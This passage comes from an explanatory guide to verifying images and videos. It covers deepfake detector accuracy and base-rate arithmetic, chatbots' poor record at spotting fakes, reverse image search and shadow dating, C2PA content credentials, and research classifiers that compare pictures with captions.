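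Detectors quickly go out of date without updates. The detectors Lin and colleagues tested included three from a DARPA programme, one of which classified more than 99% of the fake images as genuine.

Some uploaders also try to defeat detectors. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that pixel changes too small to see could hide a fake from most published detectors or make a genuine clip look fake.

### How well people do

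Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers in a meta-analysis, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. Average accuracy was about 56%, and the margin of error included 50%, so people were not reliably better than guessing. Accuracy was similar for images (53%) and video (57%). Participants in these experiments know that some items are fake, while most people scrolling through a feed have no particular reason to suspect it.

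Newer fakes are even harder to spot. In *DF26*'s experiment, people spotted fakes from current generators less reliably than those in two other collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, but judged genuine videos about as accurately. This suggests that the newer fakes are more convincing, because if participants had only become less suspicious, they would have judged the genuine videos more accurately.

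Detection software works worst on the fakes that people most need help spotting. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* mentions that leading detectors do little better than chance on Chameleon, a set of AI-generated pictures that had fooled people.

Trained analysts do much better, but they don't rely on looking alone. The seven people who labelled Deepfake-Eval-2024 also searched for the original file, read fact-checks, compared clips with full recordings and examined lips and anatomy. When a second person rechecked a tenth of the material, the two disagreed on 6.6% of videos and 9% of images, mostly about whether an item was too uncertain to label. Chandra and colleagues infer that analysts are at least 90% accurate. That estimate is probably too high, because two people can agree on a wrong answer and the team left out every file it could not settle. Still, the comparison suggests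 that taking the time to search for evidence helps more than having a sharp eye.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people now upload a suspicious picture to a chatbot and ask whether it is real. NDTV's *When AI Tries To Identify AI* (2025) reports that Filipinos did this with a viral picture of a lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal. The chatbot did not identify the picture as fake, although it had generated it.

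Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested more systematically whether chatbots can recognize fakes. Its staff had AI tools produce false evidence about US elections, including a picture of a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a fake government memo about millions of ineligible voters. They then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Ahmed (2026), who worked on the study, writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had made. His colleague Lawrence Norden called them "uniformly bad" in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, and said that they sometimes tied a generated image to a real event or named a real person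 as its photographer.

On 2 August a Californian law came into force that requires AI companies to put digital labels in the images their tools generate. When the staff tested the chatbots again, only Gemini read these hidden labels, and it did better as a result. It also answered more carefully, reporting what the label showed and advising the user to look for other sources. The others did not improve much. According to Ahmed (2026), *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, published in October, this is because most chatbots do not look for the labels.

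NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found similar failures with video in January 2026. It removed the visible watermarks from 20 false clips made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and collected 40 answers about them from each of three chatbots. NewsGuard counted 38 failures for Grok, 37 for ChatGPT and 31 for Gemini. Both tests measured only missed fakes, not how often the chatbots would call a genuine clip fake.

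Lin and colleagues' results look much better. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, had an AUC of 0.97 on political images and 0.85 on videos, higher than any academic detector. It still judged 18% of the fake images and 37% of the fake videos to be genuine, and almost all its errors were of this kind. The test material may also have raised the scores. Fact-checkers or news media had already verified every item, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the paid chatbots benefited from looking things up online. The Brennan Center's fakes were new, so there were no articles about them to find.

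A trial by Full Fact supports this explanation. In the trial's first five months, the charity recorded 39 major errors by chatbots, and most of the models it asked wrongly said that an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. Chatbots may therefore be useful for finding existing fact-checks, but there usually isn't one in the first hours of a rumour, when people most want an answer.

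### When most clips are genuine

A detector that is right 90% of the time can still be wrong about most of the clips it flags. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 clips, 2% of them fake, and its detector is right about 90% of the fakes and 90% of the genuine clips. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fakes, but it also flags 9,800 of the 98,000 genuine clips because there are so many more of them. Only 1,800 of the 11,600 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

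The same calculation works for any mix if it is written with odds:

odds that a flagged clip is fake = (fakes / genuine clips) × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

In the example, the odds are (2,000 / 98,000) × (0.9 / 0.1), or about 0.18, which is a 16% chance. The first fraction depends on the pile of clips and the second on the detector. The table shows how often a flag would be correct in three piles, using the example detector and the two CivicBench results described above.

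| Share of fakes in the pile | Catches 90%, with 10% false alarms | Catches 39%, with 5% false alarms | Catches 78%, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 14% | 24% |
| 16% | 63% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% | 89% | 94% |

The middle row uses roughly the share of AI-generated items that EDMO counted among European fact-checks in December 2025. People send fact-checkers what looks odd to them, so the same flag is much stronger evidence in a fact-checker's inbox than in a scan of a whole platform.

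A second detector helps less than it would if the two made their mistakes independently. In that case, if two 90% detectors both flagged a clip from the pile where 2% of clips are fake, it would be fake about 62% of the time. In practice detectors tend to make the same mistakes, since heavy compression or an unusual camera can mislead both at once.

### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on what happens to flagged clips. If the 11,600 flagged clips go to human reviewers, about one in six will be fake, compared with one in fifty without the detector. This saves reviewers time, and they can catch the false alarms. If the platform instead automatically labels every flagged clip "AI-generated", it mislabels 9,800 genuine ones. For nine out of ten labels to be correct when 2% of clips are fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2%. None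 of the tests described here comes close to showing a rate that low.

False alarms can also be useful to politicians. Cakiroglu and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which Donald Trump dismissed White House footage as AI-generated, although his own team had already confirmed it was genuine. A detector that wrongly flags genuine footage would appear to support a politician who makes such a claim.

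A threshold also does not carry over well from one kind of material to another. Cakiroglu and colleagues' published detectors had thresholds meant to produce 5% false alarms, but they flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the genuine political clips and 15.9% to 25.9% of the genuine clips from the US State Department. In a much smaller test in May 2026, NewsGuard gave 15 genuine images to each of five commercial tools. Two made no mistakes, but ScamAI called six of the images fake. One of ScamAI's founders said that such tools generally need high-resolution images, which files from social media often are not.

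A fairly good detector can perform badly if its threshold is set wrong. In Lin and colleagues' video test, Hive's tool had an AUC of 0.78, the highest of the three commercial products, but its accuracy was only 44.5% because it passed 66% of the fakes as genuine. (The paper describes the 66% as genuine videos mistaken for fakes, but programs that label everything fake score 0% on the same measure, so it must be the share of fakes that got through.) A lower threshold would have caught more of them. An ordinary user can't know this, because finding a good threshold takes a set of similar clips already known to be real or fake. A newsroom or platform can build such a set from its own verified footage and recheck the false alarm rate whenever the tool or the material changes.

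### Wording the finding

A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the clip is fake, because the number depends on how the developers scaled it. As the table above shows, the chance that a flagged clip is fake also depends on the collection it came from. A published finding should therefore give the name of the tool, the date, which copy the checker tested and what the tool reported. It would be accurate to write "Two of three detectors rated this copy, downloaded from Telegram, as probably AI-generated", but "AI analysis proves the video is fake" would overstate the result.

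A clean result needs even more care. The New York Times tested more than a dozen detectors and chatbots and found that the detectors were generally better at recognising genuine images than fake ones. A detector that does well on genuine images can still miss many fakes, so the checker should say no more than "we found no sign of AI generation in this copy".

Checkers should also state which part of the item their finding covers. If a clip pairs a genuine picture with a cloned voice, for example, "the voice is probably synthetic, and we found no alteration in the picture" is much more informative than "fake".

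If the detectors disagree or the only copy is a blurry repost, the checker can't tell from the file whether it is fake. On the scale that Rothermel and colleagues use, this uncertainty corresponds to an authenticity score near 0. The checker can still reach a verdict on the post if its caption gives the wrong date or place.

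## Finding where a picture came from and whether the caption fits

A photograph of a railway bridge that had collapsed into the water circulated as a scene from Russia's war against Ukraine in 2022. Even a perfect forensic detector would have passed it, because the photograph is genuine. The bridge collapsed in June 2020 in Murmansk, in the far north-west of Russia, for reasons unrelated to the war. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) takes the case from a Reuters fact-check.

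### Finding an earlier copy

A checker who doubts a picture starts with a reverse image search, which uses the picture as the query. The search engine returns pages with pictures whose embeddings are close to the query's. Uploading the sharpest, least cropped copy helps, as does trying more than one engine, because each covers different parts of the web. For a video, the checker searches with several still frames.

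A search engine returns similar-looking pictures, which may show different scenes. When Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Google's images for "collapsed railway bridge", they found a similar picture from Chile. They wanted a deceptive match to build a software test, but a hurried checker could make the same match by accident and replace one wrong place with another. Two files show the same photograph only if small details match, such as the broken edges of the bridge and the ripples on the water, after allowing for cropping and mirroring.

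Among the true copies, the checker looks for the earliest. A copy from June 2020 settles the bridge case, because a picture cannot show something that happened after its publication. If the oldest copy found dates from the day of the claimed event, the picture may still be older, since search engines miss deleted pages and private messages. Page dates can also mislead, because a website can put a new picture on an old article, so a copy in a web archive is better evidence of the date.

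A photograph's date can show that its caption is false even if nobody knows where the photograph was taken. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a post on X claiming that a photograph showed a "Muslim congresswoman" at an al-Qaeda training camp. The photograph dates from 1978, and the woman the post apparently meant was born in 1982.

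The earliest copy found is not always the original, so the checker also looks for the photographer, the news agency or a local outlet, and asks them if possible. A collapsed railway bridge usually leaves other evidence, such as local news reports and pictures from other angles. If these agree on the place, the checker no longer has to rely on one caption to identify it.

Sources have to be independent, though. Another post on X mocked students at Columbia University for misspelling "Palestine" at a protest. A user recognised the building as Tabaret Hall at the University of Ottawa, and all six people who rated the correction found it helpful. The researchers' program judged the post correct because an article it retrieved, from a site with a poor record for accuracy, repeated the Columbia story. People can make the same mistake when they count ten search results that copied one post as ten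 sources.

### Landmarks, weather and shadows

If no earlier copy turns up, the checker has to work from what is visible. *MIC* (2026) uses journalists' fact-checking guidelines to define nine types of mismatch between a picture and a claim. Each type involves a visible detail, but recognising that the detail is wrong takes knowledge of the place, the culture or the period. Road signs, number plates and uniforms are typical details. A building is stronger evidence if its position relative to something else, such as a church tower or a hill, also matches maps and street photographs.

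Weather records can rule out a date. If a caption says a picture of a snow-covered street was taken yesterday, but the temperature there was 25°C, the caption is wrong. Weather records rarely confirm a date, because a wet street, for example, fits thousands of days.

Shadows can narrow down the season. For a place in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, two formulas give the shortest shadow of the day:

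sun's height at midday = 90° − latitude + declination

shadow length = height of the object / tan(sun's height)

The declination is the latitude where the sun stands directly overhead at midday. It runs from about +23° in June to −23° in December. Murmansk lies at 69° north, so in mid-June the midday sun reaches about 44° and a 10-metre lamp post casts a shadow of about 10 metres. On 24 February, the day the full-scale invasion began, the declination was about −9.5°, so the sun reached only 11.5° in Murmansk and the same lamp post's shortest shadow was about 49 metres. In Kyiv that day it was about 17 metres. A 10-metre shadow from that lamp post would rule out both cities on that date.

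A long shadow is much weaker evidence of the date, because summer evenings also produce long shadows. The sun also reaches the same height on two dates each year, and sloping ground or a wrong guess at the lamp post's height changes the result. The method works best for rejecting a caption whose date is wrong by several months.

### Comparing the captions

Once the checker knows the picture's origin, the last step is to set the two accounts side by side.

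| | Original account | Account in circulation | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | A collapsed railway bridge | A collapsed railway bridge | No |
| When | June 2020 | 2022 | Yes |
| Where | Murmansk | Not stated, but readers would assume the war zone | Yes, with what readers would assume |
| Event | Unrelated to the war | The Russia-Ukraine war | Yes |

A vaguer caption is not necessarily false. Martins Frade, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *MultiCaption*, count two captions as contradictory only if they cannot both be true of the same picture or video. By that test, "A wrecked bridge in Russia" would not contradict a more specific caption of the same bridge.

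The bridge post scores −1 for context on the scale that Rothermel and colleagues use, which is enough to make it unacceptable. But the verdict should cover only the photograph, which shows Murmansk in June 2020 and so is not evidence about the war. It would also be false to conclude from this that the fighting had destroyed no bridges.

### Records that travel with a file

Some files carry information about their origin, which can save the checker a search. The oldest kind is metadata, which cameras and phones store with the picture. It records the device, the date and time, and sometimes the coordinates. Metadata is easy to edit, and the date and time will be wrong if the camera's clock was wrong. Many platforms and messaging apps remove it, and a screenshot doesn't keep the original's metadata. A date in the metadata is therefore a lead to check against other evidence.

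Content credentials are signed metadata that follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. According to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026), they can record which camera took a picture, which software changed it and whether AI was involved. The software calculates a hash, a short number that changes if the file changes. It stores the hash with the record and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, then recalculate the hash and see whether it matches the stored one. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed entry.

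Vela (2026), in *C2PA and Content Credentials Tools for Media Verification 2026*, rightly separates whether a credential is valid from what it records. A valid credential shows that the holder of a certain key signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since. It does not show that the scene was real, because a camera can also sign a photograph of a screen displaying a deepfake. Nor does the signature cover a caption added on social media, although a signed date of June 2020 would have exposed the false story about the bridge to anybody who opened the record. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026), in *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem*, argue more broadly that such records improve transparency but leave people to decide what to believe.

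The checking software can also fail. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) reports on a tool for Drupal, a system for building websites. The tool can miss a problem in a signed file and give the wrong verdict. Its latest update fixed several such faults, but not all.

Invisible watermarks, unlike metadata, are part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to the pixels of images from Google's AI tools, and a detector looks for the pattern. A screenshot usually keeps the watermark but loses the metadata, because it copies only the pixels. Heavy editing or running the picture through another AI model can weaken the watermark. A match is strong evidence that a Google tool processed the picture, as with the *Tehran Times* satellite image, but you can't tell from a match whether the tool generated the whole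 scene or retouched part of a real photograph.

| Record | What it supports | How a file loses it | Main risk when it is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary metadata | When, where and with what device somebody made the file | Uploading, screenshots, deliberate removal | Anyone can rewrite it |
| Content credentials | Who signed the record, and that the file has not changed since | Screenshots, or software and platforms that do not keep them | People read "signed" as "true" |
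| Invisible watermark | That a particular company's AI tool processed the picture | Heavy editing or regeneration | People read "processed by AI" as "invented" |

People can also have legitimate reasons to remove a file's credentials. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary maker films corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass the footage to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, so the file might identify her. A careful source would strip the credentials, and reporters would receive genuine footage with no provenance record attached.

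This is one reason a missing record is almost useless as evidence of whether a picture is AI-made. Suppose 90% of AI-made pictures and 95% of genuine photographs reach a checker with no record. A missing record then multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-made by 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, which lowers a 50% chance to 49%.

### How many pictures carry a record

The best available figures for late 2026 come from 31,734 checks in an image-checking tool run by a single Japanese company, Uravation (Media Innovation, *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査*, 2026). Only 5.8% of the pictures carried C2PA credentials, and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. People chose to check these pictures, so the share across the whole web could be quite different.

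In the same count, the tool separately scored pictures on their appearance, and only 39.9% of those with a record of AI generation reached 70 or more, its mark for "highly likely". A surviving record is useful because a checker relying on appearance would have had much weaker grounds for calling the rest AI-made.

Support for C2PA credentials is spreading mostly among organisations that publish pictures. blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) reports that the Norwegian company Fotoware has added credentials to the software institutions use to manage their image archives. gen-ai.news lists Apple among the companies engaging with such efforts, but this does not necessarily mean that its phones sign every photograph.

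Some newsrooms now care less about exposing fakes than about proving that their own footage is real. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, describes this shift and the experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster, and adds that Japanese broadcasters cannot carry C2PA credentials in their broadcast signals. This use of credentials makes sense because a broadcaster can sign everything it publishes but cannot make forgers sign anything. The credentials help only viewers who see the signed copy, so anyone checking an ordinary repost still has to search for its source.

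### Software that compares two captions

Researchers have tried to automate parts of this work. *COSMOS* (Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, 2021) describes a program that takes one picture and two captions that have appeared with it, and checks whether the captions conflict.

Two captions can differ and both be true. One of their pictures shows a man leaning against his truck as he watches smoke, and one caption might describe the man while another describes the smoke. The program therefore first finds the object in the picture that best fits each caption:

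score = the largest of b₁ · c, b₂ · c, and so on

Here b₁, b₂ and the rest are the embeddings of the objects, and c is the embedding of the caption. The program learned this matching from about 160,000 news pictures by learning to score each picture's own caption higher than a random one. To judge a new case, it draws a box around the object that best matches each caption. It flags the picture if the boxes overlap by more than half (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) and the similarity between the captions is below 0.5.

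The rule was right for 85% of 1,700 test cases, while a standard language model that compared only the captions was right for 77%. The rule does not identify which caption is false. It also has trouble with cases like the bridge. "A railway bridge collapsed in Murmansk in 2020" and "a railway bridge collapsed in Ukraine in 2022" are so similar that the program would probably find no conflict. Aneja and colleagues also replace names with general words such as "person" and "location" before the program reads a caption, which removes much of what a checker would compare.

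A deeper problem with the COSMOS test is that a program can score higher by ignoring the picture. In *VERITE*, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that one of their programs scored 72.6% from the caption alone and 66.9% when it also used the picture. They also examined 200 of the test's false picture-caption pairs and judged that 48% were false claims in which nearly all the misleading content came from one part, usually the text. The test therefore cannot measure whether a program understands how picture and caption fit together.

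MultiCaption is a newer collection for the same task, with 11,088 pairs of captions in 64 languages. One of its cases is an Italian Navy photograph of an overcrowded migrant boat off Libya, released on 25 May 2016. In 2023 people reused it in English and Urdu posts about a disaster off Greece. Martins Frade and colleagues took contradictory pairs from the titles of fact-checks, but kept only titles that give the picture's true origin without denying the claim. In COSMOS, 56% of the contradictory pairs contain a denial that gives the contradiction away.

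The captions contradict each other in 3,219 pairs and don't in 7,869. People checked 1,422 of the pairs by hand. GPT-5 labelled another 2,072 contradictions, and about 89% of the pairs it accepted in a trial were right. The team inferred other labels from the rule that if caption X contradicts Y, and X is compatible with Z, then Y contradicts Z. This rule can fail because "Greece, 2023" contradicts "Libya, 2016" and is compatible with "a boat in trouble", but "a boat in trouble" doesn't contradict "Libya, 2016". The inferred label is correct only if Z repeats X closely, so some of these labels are probably wrong.

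Mistral, a fairly small language model, reached an F1 of 0.91 on 4,920 test pairs after training on the collection, up from 0.73 before. Gemma, another model, had not been trained on the collection and called every pair a contradiction, yet it still scored 0.66, which makes 0.66 a better baseline than zero. The models read only text, and they can't identify which of two conflicting captions is wrong without the true caption. They could help a checker who has already found the original compare the two captions faster, especially when the captions are in different languages.

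### Software that judges one caption

Most posts have only one caption, and training a program to judge whether it fits the picture takes many examples of wrong pairings. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) produced such examples automatically in *NewsCLIPpings*. They took pictures and captions from *The Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and *The Washington Post*, and used software to match each caption with a plausible photograph from another story. The software chose a photograph that fitted the caption's words, had a similar caption, showed the same person on another occasion, or showed the same type of place. For example, it paired a caption about the Fukushima disaster with a photograph of a highway wrecked by an earthquake in Chile. The full collection has about 988,000 pairs.

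These pairings fool people. Luo and colleagues asked five people to judge each of 200 pairs and told them not to use a search engine. The participants recognised 96% of the genuine pairs but only 35% of the mismatched ones. They were right 59% of the time on pairs where they said a search would help, and 76% of the time on the others.

VERITE tests programs on 1,000 pairs of pictures and captions, built from 338 fact-checking articles by Snopes and Reuters. The pairs are 338 pictures with their true captions, the same 338 pictures with false captions, and 324 true captions with a wrong picture. A program that looks only at pictures cannot tell the first two groups apart, because they use the same pictures. The false captions are rumours that fact-checkers had investigated, but the researchers chose the wrong pictures themselves, as they did with the bridge in Chile.

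### A high score for the wrong reason

By 2024 elaborate programs were scoring around 90% on NewsCLIPpings. *Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) then introduced a very simple one, MUSE. It searches the web for pictures using the caption and for text using the picture, and keeps the closest result from each search. It then measures how similar the post's picture, the post's caption and these two results are to one another, and a small classifier learns to recognise true pairs from the six similarity scores. MUSE does not check whether a date or a place is right. It scored 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings, and 80.5% on VERITE when it had to separate true pairs from those with a wrong picture.

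The table gives the median for the three most useful similarities, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Pairs | Picture and caption | Picture and closest picture found | Caption and closest text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings, true | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| NewsCLIPpings, mismatched | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| VERITE, true | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| VERITE, wrong picture | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
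| VERITE, false caption | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

The true pairs in NewsCLIPpings come from four large news sites, so a search often finds the original article, with the same photograph and nearly the same words. For a mismatched pair, searching for the caption finds the article it came from, which has a different photograph. MUSE only has to check whether the search results match the pair. This pattern is so simple that one version of MUSE performed well after training on 710 pairs.

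This crude form of reverse image search finds wrong pictures, but it fails when the picture is right for the story and one fact in the caption is wrong, as with the bridge. MUSE caught only 12.4% of VERITE's false captions and accepted 89.9% of the true ones, an average of 51.2%, which is about the same as guessing. The false captions even matched the text from the search more closely than the true ones did (0.46 against 0.32). A likely reason is that many pages, including fact-checks, quote the false version.

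MUSE's macro-F1 on ordinary posts from X was 53.4%. Macro-F1 is a different measure from the accuracy figures above, but true and false posts were about equally common in this test, so guessing would score about 50%. The researchers had trained MUSE on posts from the same collection, so unfamiliar material alone cannot explain the poor result. On later posts, with evidence limited to articles published before each post, MUSE scored 49.4%. A rumour usually has no matching article on its first day, and the photograph in a false post may appear widely online.

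Other test sets allow different shortcuts. In *An In-Depth Survey on Multimodal Automatic Fact-Checking Datasets*, Gallegos Carvajal, Portelli and colleagues (2026) warn of "information leaks", where the evidence given to a program includes fact-checkers' articles that usually state the verdict. Pictures can also reveal the verdict, so the prompts behind *RW-Post* (2026) tell a model to look for images that fact-checkers have stamped with words such as "fake" or "altered".

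A fairer design follows the order in which a checker works. *RCMN* (2026) notes that COVE, the system by Tonglet and colleagues, reconstructs parts of a picture's original context before it judges the caption. The tests on posts from X suggest that this context matters. When the researchers withheld reverse image search results from their own program, its macro-F1 fell from 70.8% to 64.0% on the 120 posts with the clearest labels. On all 557 test posts it fell only from 63.1% to 61.8%, and withholding text search results lowered it more.

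## Classifiers that read the words and the picture together

Searching the web takes time and often turns up nothing about a new rumour, so many researchers train classifiers that judge a post from its words and picture alone. These classifiers differ mainly in how they combine the two, a step called fusion.

### Three levels of fusion

One encoder turns the picture into an embedding, v, and another turns the text into an embedding, t, each a list of several hundred numbers. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) compares three ways to turn these lists into a verdict.

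Early fusion puts the two lists end to end and trains one classifier, h, on the result:

verdict = h([v ; t])

Mid fusion first trains one classifier on the pictures alone and another on the texts alone. Each produces a raw score, s, which can be any number, and a final classifier learns from the two scores:

verdict = h([s_picture ; s_text])

Late fusion turns each score into a probability before joining them:

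p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

verdict = h([p_picture ; p_text])

If the picture classifier gives a score of 2 and the text classifier gives −1, mid fusion passes on 2 and −1, while late fusion passes on the probabilities 0.88 and 0.27. Both pairs carry the same information, because each score corresponds to exactly one probability, so the two methods should perform about equally well. Abdali and colleagues describe a simpler kind of late fusion that takes the average or maximum of the separate results and doesn't need a final classifier.

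In mid and late fusion, the final classifier should not learn from scores that earlier classifiers gave to their own training examples. Classifiers are usually too confident about examples they were trained on, so the final classifier would rely on those scores too much. To avoid this, Sharma and Patil divided the training data into five parts and scored each part with classifiers trained on the other four.

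### Why adding is not enough

Suppose a newspaper publishes a photograph of a flooded street captioned "Flood in the town centre" and one of a burning warehouse captioned "Fire at the warehouse". Somebody then swaps the captions. Both pairs are now false, although both photographs are genuine and each caption accurately describes the other photograph.

A linear classifier on the joined embeddings calculates

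score = w · v + u · t + c

where w and u are lists of weights and c is a constant. The first term depends only on the picture and the second only on the caption. Write P(A) and P(B) for the picture terms, and C(a) and C(b) for the caption terms. The scores of the two matching pairs add up to

[P(A) + C(a) + c] + [P(B) + C(b) + c]

and those of the two swapped pairs add up to

[P(A) + C(b) + c] + [P(B) + C(a) + c]

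These totals contain the same terms, so they are equal. If some threshold k had both matching pairs above it and both swapped pairs below it, the first total would be more than 2k and the second less than 2k. That is impossible for equal totals, so no choice of weights can separate the matching pairs from the swapped ones.

Multiplying a value for the picture by a value for the caption does work. Let x be +1 for the flood picture and −1 for the fire picture, and let y be +1 for the flood caption and −1 for the fire caption. The table compares x × y with one possible sum, in which the pictures contribute 2 and 1 and the captions contribute 3 and 0.

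| Picture | Caption | True? | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Flood | Yes | 5 | +1 |
| Fire | Fire | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| Flood | Fire | No | 2 | −1 |
| Fire | Flood | No | 4 | −1 |

Mid and late fusion have a worse problem with these four pairs. Each picture and each caption appears once in a true pair and once in a false one, so well-trained picture and caption classifiers can only give each a 50% chance of being in a true pair. All four pairs then reach the final classifier as the same two numbers, and no classifier, however complex, can tell them apart. Early fusion keeps the information, so a classifier that can combine a condition on the picture with a condition on the text may still find the pattern.

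Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, tested models on artificial data in which the right answer depended on the sign of a product of two lists of numbers. A linear model was right 52.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, while two models that could multiply were right about 99% of the time.

### Products and cross-attention

With real embeddings, the simplest product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

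v · t = v₁t₁ + v₂t₂ + v₃t₃ + …

This product is meaningful only if both encoders use the same kind of list. CLIP's do, because its training on 400 million pictures pulled each picture's embedding towards that of its own text. But a high product means only that the caption fits the picture, and a caption that fits can still be false. A caption can also fail to fit without being false. Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2024) point out in *MemeCLIP* that memes often set words against a picture for irony, while CLIP's training pulls their embeddings together. Their system leaves CLIP unchanged and adds one small trained layer for text and another for images to separate the embeddings again.

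Cross-attention works on smaller pieces. The program splits the picture into patches and gives each patch a key, k, and a value, z, both lists of numbers. Each word gets a query, q. The word's weight for patch j is

weight_j = e^(q · k_j / √D) / (the same expression added up over all patches)

where D is the length of the lists. The word then receives the weighted average of the patches' values. Suppose a caption says that two leaders mourn, and the picture has three patches: a smiling face, a hand and a wall. If q · k / √D is 3 for the face and 0 for the others, the face gets a weight of 0.91 and each of the others 0.045. The program can now compare "mourn" with a smile. Because the weights come from products of word and patch, the result is no longer a picture part plus a text part.

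A model that can multiply may still not do so. Hessel and Lee test for this by replacing a model's scores with the closest possible sum of a text score and a picture score. For each post, they add the average score of its text across all pictures to the average score of its picture across all texts, then subtract the overall average. For the flood and fire pairs, this turns every product score into 0, which is no better than guessing. On seven real tasks with social media posts, however, the replacement often made little or no difference. The models could do more than add, but most of their success came from using the text and the picture separately.

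### The Hateful Memes test

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at Facebook, introduced the best-known test of whether a classifier can read words and pictures together. Its example is the sentence "love the way you smell today", which is an insult over a picture of a skunk and a compliment over a picture of roses. For each hateful meme in their collection, the researchers looked for a replacement picture that made it harmless, and for a replacement text that did the same. A program that reads only the words or only the picture will therefore often see the same input with opposite labels.

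The collection has 10,000 memes, and half of those in the test set are hateful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A text-only model was right 62.8% of the time and a picture-only model 52.7%. Averaging their scores gave 63.2%, and joining their embeddings gave 61.5%, slightly worse than the text-only model. The best model, which let words and image regions interact throughout, reached 69.5%, while people reached 84.7%. These are old models, but researchers still use the collection, for example in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025).

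Papers use "early fusion" to mean different things. Kiela and colleagues use it for models in which words and image regions interact. They call joining the embeddings "middle" fusion, while Sharma and Patil call that early fusion.

The test is also a little easier than the flood and fire pairs. The skunk meme has one variant with roses instead of the skunk and another with the text "skunks have a very particular smell". If the skunk and the compliment each add 1 and everything else adds 0, only the insult scores 2, so adding the scores is enough to separate the three memes. A program must read both the words and the picture to classify each group of memes, but it doesn't necessarily have to multiply them. The interacting models did better, which suggests that interaction helped, although some of them also had better picture features.

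The same idea is useful for misinformation, though falsehood is different from hate. In NewsCLIPpings, the collection of mismatched news photographs, Luo and colleagues used every caption once in a true pair and once in a false one, so the caption alone can't show whether a pair is true.

### Collections of manufactured fakes

Other researchers alter the pictures and captions themselves. In *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, Shao, Wu and Liu (2023) built DGM4 from 230,000 news pairs from the same four outlets as NewsCLIPpings. They left 77,426 pairs untouched and altered the other 152,574 in four ways.

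| Alteration | How the software makes it | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Replaces the largest face with a random celebrity's | 66,722 |
| Face attribute | Changes the expression to an opposite one, such as a smile to anger | 56,411 |
| Text swap | Substitutes a caption that names the same person but describes something else | 43,546 |
| Text attribute | Replaces emotional words with their opposites | 18,588 |

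The counts add up to more than 152,574 because 32,693 pairs have both an altered picture and altered text. About 81% of the altered pairs have an altered face. The researchers also compressed, blurred or otherwise degraded half of the collection, as social media would.

Their own program, HAMMER, uses cross-attention in both directions and marks the altered face or words. It had an AUC of 0.93 on the whole collection. For altered pictures, a version without the text did almost as well (0.940 against 0.944). For altered text, a version without the picture had an AUC of only 0.76, against 0.93 for the full program. This makes sense because a swapped face can leave traces in the file whatever the caption says, while a caption from another story is normal English, and the only evidence against it is that it doesn't fit the picture.

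DGM4's labels record whether software altered an image-caption pair, not whether the pair's claim is false. If somebody swaps the face in a photograph of a minister opening a hospital, the caption may still be accurate. The dataset also covers only four kinds of alteration, and all its pictures show people.

*MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 11,000 pairs of text and picture. Of these, 30% are true, 30% have false text, 10% have a false picture and 30% have a picture and text that don't match. The false texts are rumours from fact-checking sites, altered Wikipedia sentences and claims made up by ChatGPT. Each comes with a supporting picture from an image generator or a news archive. For the false pictures, the team chose 550 misleading Photoshop edits from Reddit and made the rest with Midjourney, an image generator. For one, they kept a true caption about boats on the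 Thames and generated a picture with the Queen's face in the river. The mismatched pairs come partly from NewsCLIPpings and DGM4.

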